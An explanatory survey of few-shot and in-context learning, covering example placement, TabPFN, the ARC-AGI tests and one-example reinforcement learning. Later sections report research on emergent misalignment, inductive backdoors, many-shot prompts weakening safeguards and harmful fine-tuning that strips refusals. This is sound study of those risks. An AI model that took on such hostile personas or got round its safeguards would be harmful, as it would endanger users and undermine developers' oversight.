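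One proposal for a task with a prior of zero is to divide it into steps the model already knows. In a test of this, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to add six-digit numbers and then given a fixed plan for adding seven-digit ones. A plan made of familiar operations gave steadier results from step to step. Another plan, which required seven-digit additions along the way, did worse than asking for the answer directly. Errors add up across steps, so one step the model cannot do may spoil the whole calculation.

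### The order and position of examples

The order of the examples makes no difference in the Bayesian calculation, because the final odds are a product, but it can affect real models. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) cites an earlier study in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by about 15 points in either direction. Cobbina and Zhou kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole block, placing it at the start or end of the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or before or after the question in the user's message.

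They tested ten open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. On a news-classification task, moving the block of examples changed up to 45.5% of the smallest Qwen model's predictions. Larger models' predictions usually changed less. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model's answers and under 10% of the 70-billion-weight model's.

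Examples often worked best at the start of the system prompt, but not always. On school arithmetic, putting them after the question instead reduced the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for the smaller Llama model and raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the larger. The paper gives the greatest change in accuracy as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so the general pattern is more reliable than the extremes. Developers choosing a position should test several on the model they will use.

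De Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference, and that the gaps between different kinds of prompt narrowed with more examples. His prompts contained up to 100 examples of formal tasks, while Cobbina and Zhou used five examples of ordinary language tasks. The number and type of examples may explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this directly.

### Do examples still help models that reason?

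Early language models often did better on arithmetic when the examples showed the working as well as the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this still holds, using GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It compares questions alone, questions followed by "Let's think step by step", and prompts with between one and sixteen worked examples, taken either from the dataset or from the model's own correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best result for each kind of example.

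| Model | Question alone | "Step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The dataset's examples lowered the accuracy of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of copying the examples' style and format while solving the problem. Mathstral's own solutions, written in its usual style, lowered accuracy much less when used as examples. Llama, the general model, gained 13 points from the dataset's examples, but slightly more from the prompt "Let's think step by step".

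Examples clearly affected the format. With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% when the researchers accepted only answers in the dataset's notation, and 86.9% when they then asked it to state its final answer as a number. The model could solve most of the problems but had not picked up the notation. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also reports that worked examples mainly help strong models match the expected answer format, and that these models tend to ignore the reasoning in the examples.

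Pushkin and colleagues' three models all date from 2024 and are small by current standards. It is plausible that worked examples of familiar problems add little for the reasoning models of 2026, but this is an extrapolation. Examples still matter when they contain information that the model cannot get elsewhere, such as the hidden rule in the ARC tests, a laboratory's private labelling scheme, or the biologist's own names for her beetles, which a model could not work out by reasoning.

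### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

As models became able to read longer inputs, users could put a whole training set in the prompt. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied this in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). De Wynter reports that they found gains from additional examples on tasks with and without natural language, although their main results came from a single model. In his own tests of four models, performance peaked at 50 to 100 examples, which fits this pattern. Pan and colleagues' results also fit, since a model given meaningless labels has to learn the mapping from the examples.

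More examples do not help on every task. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, going from eight examples to sixteen usually changed accuracy by less than two points, and sometimes lowered it for Qwen when the examples came from the dataset. If the model can already solve the problem, more examples add little.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from memory. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) tested how much of several datasets GPT-4 could reproduce. The rate was 18% to 63.5% with few examples and 24% to 75% with many, more than double the rate with none. The rate was highest with about 25 examples or more. A longer prompt may therefore help the model recall a public benchmark as well as work out the task. A private test set would avoid this problem.

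Long prompts also take more computation to process. If each example takes 200 tokens, a thousand take 200,000, and the model has to process them again for every new question unless the provider stores the intermediate results. Fine-tuning on the same examples takes computation at the start, but the prompts stay short. Someone with a thousand labelled examples can choose between these methods, whereas the biologist, with a hundred, could fit them all in a prompt. Long runs of examples can also weaken the safeguards that developers build into a model.

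### TabPFN and tables of data

TabPFN applies in-context learning to tables instead of text. Each row is a case, such as a patient, and the columns hold measurements, except for one that holds the label. The user gives the network the labelled rows together with the rows to classify, and the network computes a probability for each possible label in a single pass. The labelled rows are its training set, but it takes them as input and its weights do not change.

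Its pre-training uses artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a new random rule that connects the columns to a label, generates the rows from that rule, and hides some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the other rows, and training adjusts its weights to make the right labels more probable. This resembles the training episodes of Matching Networks, which use photographs instead of generated tables.

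*Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to Bayesian inference. The best possible predictor on tables generated this way is the Bayesian one, which averages over all the rules, weighting each by its probability given the labelled rows. The network's prior is therefore the mixture of rules that the program generates. Its designers can choose that mixture more precisely than they could with text from the internet.

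Tanna and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs compared TabPFN with boosted decision trees, the usual choice for tabular data. These methods build many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three collections of datasets.

| Collection | TabPFN | XGBoost | CatBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENT (155 datasets) | 85.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
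| OpenML-CC18 (63) | 87.1 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| TabZilla (27) | 87.5 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

TabPFN led the best tree method by about one point on each collection. On tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, it scored 83.3% and XGBoost 81.7%. On tables with more than 10,000 rows, LightGBM scored 88.8% and TabPFN 87.8%. This fits the idea that a prior matters most when data are scarce. But a table with several hundred rows still has many more than a few examples per class, and these averages do not show how TabPFN would do with five per class.

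Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Training all of TabPFN's weights on the labelled rows lowered its accuracy from 83.3% to 82.2% on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, but raised it from 91.3% to 93.5% on tables with more than 100 columns. TabICL, a similar network built for larger tables, fell from 86.7% to 68.4% on OpenML-CC18 after the same kind of fine-tuning. Tanna and colleagues raised TabPFN's accuracy on that collection from 87.1% to 88.4% by fine-tuning it in episodes. Training in episodes continues to exercise the network's ability to read a table as its training set, which its predictions depend on.

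## Inferring a new rule from a few demonstrations: the ARC tests

TabPFN does well partly because the tables it was trained on resemble the tables people later give it. The ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests are meant to measure learning without that kind of preparation. Each puzzle has its own rule, which a person or program has to infer from a few demonstrations.

A demonstration is an input grid paired with the output grid that the rule makes from it. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle has at least two demonstrations, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to construct the whole output grid for each test input and gets two attempts.

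### One small puzzle

An invented puzzle uses 5×5 grids that are black apart from a few coloured shapes. In the first demonstration, the input has a blue square of four cells on the left and a single red cell on the right, and the output has only the blue square. Several rules fit this demonstration: erase anything red, erase the shape on the right, erase single cells, or erase the smaller shape.

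In the second demonstration, a single yellow cell on the left disappears and a row of three green cells on the right stays. That rules out the first two candidate rules. In the third, an orange pair disappears and a column of four grey cells stays, so the rule is not about single cells either.

"Erase the smaller shape" reproduces all three demonstration outputs. But the test input has three shapes, of one, two and four cells. "Erase the smallest shape" would leave two of them, and "keep only the largest shape" would leave one. Both rules fit the demonstrations because each demonstration had two shapes. With two attempts, a solver can submit both answers. The designers of real puzzles intend the demonstrations to determine a single answer, and would probably have included one with three shapes.

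A solver can check a candidate rule before answering by running it on the demonstration inputs and comparing the results with the demonstration outputs, cell by cell. This check is much stricter than matching a few yes-or-no labels, because a single 5×5 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10²⁵ ways, and a rule picked blindly has practically no chance of reproducing the right one. But the check cannot exclude a wrong rule that agrees with the right rule on every demonstration and differs on the test input. A program that tries more candidates will also find more of these wrong rules, and it can only use its prior to choose among the rules that pass.

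### Why the puzzles avoid stored knowledge

François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), along with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure, because a system with unlimited priors or experience can be highly skilled and still barely generalise. The puzzles therefore require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what children typically know before age four, such as what counts as an object and very simple arithmetic.

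Two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. The foundation describes the puzzles as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

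### Four ways to find the rule

The earliest successful programs searched for the rule by trial and error. The winner of a 2020 competition combined operations from a hand-written library in every way it could and scored about 20% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For the invented puzzle, the operations might be "find the shapes", "sort them by size" and "erase". The demonstrations are used only to check each program, and the people who wrote the library supply everything else. With 100 operations there are 100 million four-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones, so the search soon becomes too slow. Some later entrants relied on a language model's pre-training instead of a library. They had the model write candidate rules in Python or English, test them on the demonstrations and revise the ones that failed.

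Test-time training fine-tunes a pre-trained network on a puzzle's demonstrations just before the network answers. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues described a version in 2024. With three demonstrations, a program can treat each in turn as the question and the other two as its demonstrations, which makes three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and mirroring the grids turns the three puzzles into 24, and swapping colours makes many more.

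This method reached 53.5% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, used it to score 24.0% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC's 4-billion-weight network also relied heavily on artificial puzzles the team had generated, so it learned from much more than the demonstrations.

In 2025 some very small networks did surprisingly well. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a list of working numbers. In each round it updates the working numbers several times, using the question, the draft and the current numbers, and then revises the draft. It gives its answer after up to 16 rounds.

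CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, relies even less on outside data. Its network has 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, another use of Occam's razor. Anything it does not learn from the demonstrations must come from the network's design and this preference for short descriptions. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This is good evidence that a few demonstrations can be enough without practice on other puzzles, though only on a minority of the easier puzzles.

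Reasoning models work in text instead, proposing a rule, applying it and correcting it. The amount of text varies widely. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini's Deep Think mode used 138,000. More checking helps on harder puzzles. The company Poetiq wrote a program that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, and ARC Prize verified that it raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% with the same demonstrations. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. By its own account, Poetiq reached similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

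### How much practice contributes

When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and the best reported scores passed 90% in 2026. Each puzzle still gave only a few demonstrations, so the gain came from changes in the systems.

Chollet and colleagues believe that part of this came from practice on similar puzzles. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's data files use these codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could mass-produce practice material by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a private puzzle would still be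 new to the model but would probably use a familiar type of rule, so the model would have less to infer from the demonstrations.

The colour codes aren't enough to establish this theory, because ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could have learned the codes from them without any special training. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

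Adding solved examples from other puzzles to the prompt can help a language model solve a new one. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruit names on a hidden grid and showed models a random walk across it. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of another. Adding solved examples from other grids, with the fruits rearranged, improved their accuracy, although these examples did not reveal where the fruits were on the new grid. The models' internal features contained the new grid's layout about equally well with or without the added examples, but their predictions depended more on that layout when the examples were included. The researchers report that examples from other puzzles also helped on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

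### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells and can take at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each action, with the grids before and after it, is in effect an example that the player collects for itself.

The scoring rewards players that need few of these examples. For each completed level, the score is

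(human actions / system's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If that person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans solve 100%" describes the group rather than each tester. OpenAI estimated from gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

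When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a hidden set of 55 games. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on that set, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember from earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

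OpenAI had complained about this in July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Verified by ARC Prize |
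|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, at launch | Hidden | 0.50% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | No, OpenAI's own |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% | No, OpenAI's own |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Hidden | 62.7% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Hidden | 99.9% | Yes |

Scores on the public games are not comparable with scores on the hidden ones, because the hidden games are harder and ARC Prize deliberately made them different. In another self-reported result, the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard.

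### What Astra's score is evidence of

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the Standard harness. It also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

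TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. A harness can contain solutions to particular games. ARC Prize saw one harness, whose developers had worked with a few of the public games, raise Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0.0% on another. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter manages memory and contains nothing about particular games. It gave Astra a much better chance to use what it had learned, but Astra still had to infer the rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the objection that rival developers have no access to the adapter. That is a good reason to compare companies on the Standard harness, but it does little to discredit the higher score.

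ARC Prize also found that Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The organisation had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. It now calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim it is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. The scores also do not show how much Astra had practised on similar games before the test.

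Astra used few examples, but its runs were expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished, so a game finished by a tester cost about one-nineteenth as much. The 62.7% run cost even more, $26,098.

In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to plan routes and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A player can discover a wrong rule within a move or two of a game and correct it, but rechecking the demonstrations in the puzzle with three shapes would not have revealed the mistake, because the evidence against the wrong rule was in an answer the solver had not seen.

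## Training a language model on one or a few examples

Test-time training fits a network to one ARC puzzle, and the changed weights are used only to answer that puzzle. A developer can also train a language model on a single example and keep the new weights for all later use. This can improve the model far more than one would expect from the example's content, and it can change behaviour unrelated to the example.

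### One mathematics problem, repeated

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, on one algebra problem. In the problem, the wind's pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. Given one measurement, the model has to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a larger sail. The answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.7, although the dataset gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

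Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final number matched the dataset's and 0 otherwise. The training program then compared each answer with the other answers in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. With 6.3% of answers matching, about 41% of groups contain at least one rewarded answer, so about 52 of the 128 groups would contribute to the first step.

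The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests before training, after training on the sail problem alone, and after training on 1,209 problems that included it.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

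Training the smallest model on a geometry problem worked slightly better than training it on the sail problem. The geometry problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on all 1,209 problems.

The researchers used much more than one labelled example to get these results. To rank the problems, they first trained the model on all 1,209, and they used the test questions to decide which stage of training to report. But the results didn't depend much on which problem they chose. Of fourteen problems they tried one at a time, twelve raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points.

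The model learned to solve its one training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, its average test score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Rewards have little effect once nearly every answer is right, but the training also included a term that encourages varied outputs. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this term led the model to try other approaches while the reward kept them correct. Without the term, the model improved little after step 150. Very late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, but its answers to test questions remained readable.

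### How much the example teaches

Several of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the ability was already in the model. The model received almost no reward on two of the fourteen problems, because one had a wrong label and the other was too hard. Training on each still raised MATH500 accuracy, by 18 and 9 points respectively. Twenty training steps with no reward, only the term that encourages varied outputs, raised accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%.

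The model improved partly because, before this training, it often rambled without reaching a final answer. When the researchers rewarded any answer in the required format, right or wrong, the average over the six tests rose from 17.6% to 29.2%. Rewarding the correct answer to the sail problem raised it to 35.0%. So rewarding the format alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

The correct label mattered for the rest. On MATH500, the model reached 74.8% with the label 12.8, 73.4% with 12.7, and 57.0% with the wrong label 4, which it sometimes produced. The absurd label 929725 did less harm (64.4%), presumably because the model never produced that answer and so was never rewarded for bad reasoning.

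Putting the solved sail problem in the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat few-shot prompting before anyone claims that it improves reasoning. It did so here, but by only 2.8 points. Training helped the smaller Qwen model much more than prompting did, with average scores of 35.0% and 25.5% respectively.

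Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how little information the rewards need to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many problems, deciding each reward by a coin toss, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, compared with 26.0 for the one-example method and 29.1 for correct rewards. Random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo2, another family of open models. Shao and colleagues also tried one-example training on ten models, and with few exceptions it helped only the Qwen models.

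A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so researchers have looked for another cause of the improvement. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is 20%. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes would cancel on average. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, and after a fall of more than 20% it does the reverse. A token that starts with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 108%. Clipping can therefore block only decreases for that token, which favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

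One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason in Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 answers did this. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, about 90% or more of its answers used code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would have added only about eight points, and an increase to 100% less than twelve. Using code more often therefore cannot explain the whole 21-point gain.

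Memorisation is another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers, and traces the change to particular layers.

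This also affects the one-example results, which rely heavily on MATH500 and other older tests. The newest of Wang and colleagues' six tests was AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions. Training the smallest Qwen model on the sail problem raised its score on AIME 2025 from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one question. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 8.3%, so this test is too small to show whether either method taught the model much.

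Contamination does not explain everything, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic problems to compare two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from soon after its developers had switched to more selected, task-focused data. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. When trained on answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference must therefore come from what the later copy had already learned.

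The more dramatic results come from single runs. On answers written by the earlier copy, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain across all sixteen runs was 4.5 points. The best run accounts for nearly all of that average, since the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run also requires a test with correct answers, so the selection reintroduces information about correctness.

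*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The disagreement is over how training brings out an existing ability. There is already strong evidence that one-example training on Qwen mostly works by bringing out such an ability, and the weak results on Llama fit that explanation.

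### Effects beyond the examples

Training can also bring out harmful habits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure code did not, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code but with requests that said the code was for a computer security class.

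Training on thousands of examples is not few-shot learning, and models trained on fewer distinct examples misbehaved less, even with the same number of training steps. But a model's behavior can change broadly without thousands of examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for about two hundred bird species. The model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention.

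As with the beetle photographs, more than one rule fits the examples. The bird data fits both "use old names for birds" and "write as people did in the nineteenth century". Flawed code fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", but mentioning a security class gives the code an innocent explanation. Which rule the model adopts depends on what pre-training has made easy to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models learn general misbehaviour more easily and stably than narrow misbehaviour.

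One explanation for this easy rule is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says that flawed code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters. Researchers have found an internal "toxic persona" feature that they can strengthen or weaken to change how much a model misbehaves. But the paper argues that the shift is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart.

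Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for measurements that predict the effect. They fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights on flawed code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and other narrow material, then had another model score the alignment of their answers to unrelated questions. Alignment usually got worse as the model fitted its training data more closely. In one set of runs on financial advice, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved clearly better on other questions.

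The damage varied across questions, and the model's internal features for a question, measured before fine-tuning, accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. Questions whose features overlapped more with those of the training questions also tended to change in a more similar way. Training on data that did not look harmful, the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Most of these experiments used Qwen models and LoRA, so other models may behave differently.

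The training context also affects how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that some trained behaviours spread widely to other contexts, but that describing the behaviour in the training prompts can make it less common there. This agrees with the security-class control.

### One example that restores refusals

Fine-tuning a language model on very few examples can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that one example can also restore that safeguard. They fine-tuned models on harmful material, then trained them for ten passes on one example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that each model failed to refuse, as judged by a separate classifier.

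| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, though with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allowed.

The choice of safety example affected the failure rate. Zhang, He and colleagues selected their example from 256 candidates with a procedure that used harmful examples and the original model's responses to them. In a test on Llama-2-7B, general refusals reduced the failure rate from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while refusals about particular kinds of harm reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. More safety examples added little protection and began to lower performance on the trained task.

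They attribute this to the correction needing very few directions in the space of weights. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and it can be split into rank-1 pieces of different sizes, like the pieces that make up a LoRA correction. Each piece's share of the total is based on the square of its size, so if the sizes were 3, 1 and 0, the largest piece would account for 9/10. In the four open models they examined, the 20 largest pieces accounted for between 86% and 95% of the gradient from the safety example, although the matrices have thousands of rows and columns.

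Some of this follows from the length of the example. Each token adds at most one rank-1 component to the gradient, so a short refusal cannot produce thousands of large components. Two other findings are better evidence. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average over the whole safety set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Changing the weights along only 20 of these directions was enough to restore refusals. The fine-tuned models had apparently kept most of what they needed to refuse, and one example was enough to make them use it again.

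### Why tests must reach beyond the trained task

The same experiments show that a test of the trained task can reveal little about the rest of a model's behaviour. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL database queries, with or without harmful examples mixed in. The SQL score measures how closely a query's wording matches the reference query.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | SQL score | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
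|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| SQL | 98.3 | 18.5 |
| SQL, then one safety example | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| SQL with harmful examples | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| SQL with harmful examples, then one safety example | 97.1 | 0.0 |

All four trained models write SQL about equally well, but one refuses every harmful test request and another refuses almost none. Even the model trained only on SQL, with nothing harmful in its data, refuses less often than it did before training. Adding more SQL questions to the test would make the SQL score more precise, but would not show these differences in refusal.

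A developer therefore needs to ask the model the same wide range of questions before and after fine-tuning, including questions on subjects far from the training data. Testing refusals alone is not enough, because a model can refuse every request for help with a crime and still give reckless financial advice in answer to an ordinary question. Zhang, He and colleagues' measures were not designed to detect such advice.

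When testing a model, the number of different questions matters more than the number of answers to each. When Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared learning schedules using 24 questions, one schedule seemed to beat another by as much as 16 or 17 points at the same or lower training loss, even though the model had answered each question 100 times. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was between about 1.5 and 4 points. Most of the apparent advantage came from the particular questions in the small set.

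Some of these wider effects may be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they also gave unsafe advice about home repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates followed a nearly straight line as training progressed. Where such a line holds, a developer could estimate the home-repair rate from the medical rate. But the developer needs home-repair tests to find the line in the first place, and there may be other subjects that nobody has thought to test.

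The biologist would face this problem if she fine-tuned a language model on her museum's labels and those labels used nineteenth-century names for the beetles. The model could score perfectly on other labels from the same drawers, and she might discover only later that it also gives nineteenth-century advice on handling arsenic, which curators once used to preserve specimens.

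## Hyperdimensional computing

Hyperdimensional computing represents every item, whether a colour, a sound or a whole photograph, as a hypervector, a list of thousands of numbers. To train a classifier, it adds together the hypervectors of each class's examples, and the basic version uses each example only once. A new item gets the label of the class whose sum is most similar to its own hypervector. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of rounds of gradient calculation to train a language model on a single mathematics problem.

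The method comes from attempts to model how brains might store structured information. In the 1990s Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations and Pentti Kanerva developed binary spatter codes, two systems for combining long random vectors. Kanerva's tutorial essay *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009) set out the common principles. Hardware engineers later took up the idea because the arithmetic is simple enough for small, low-power chips.

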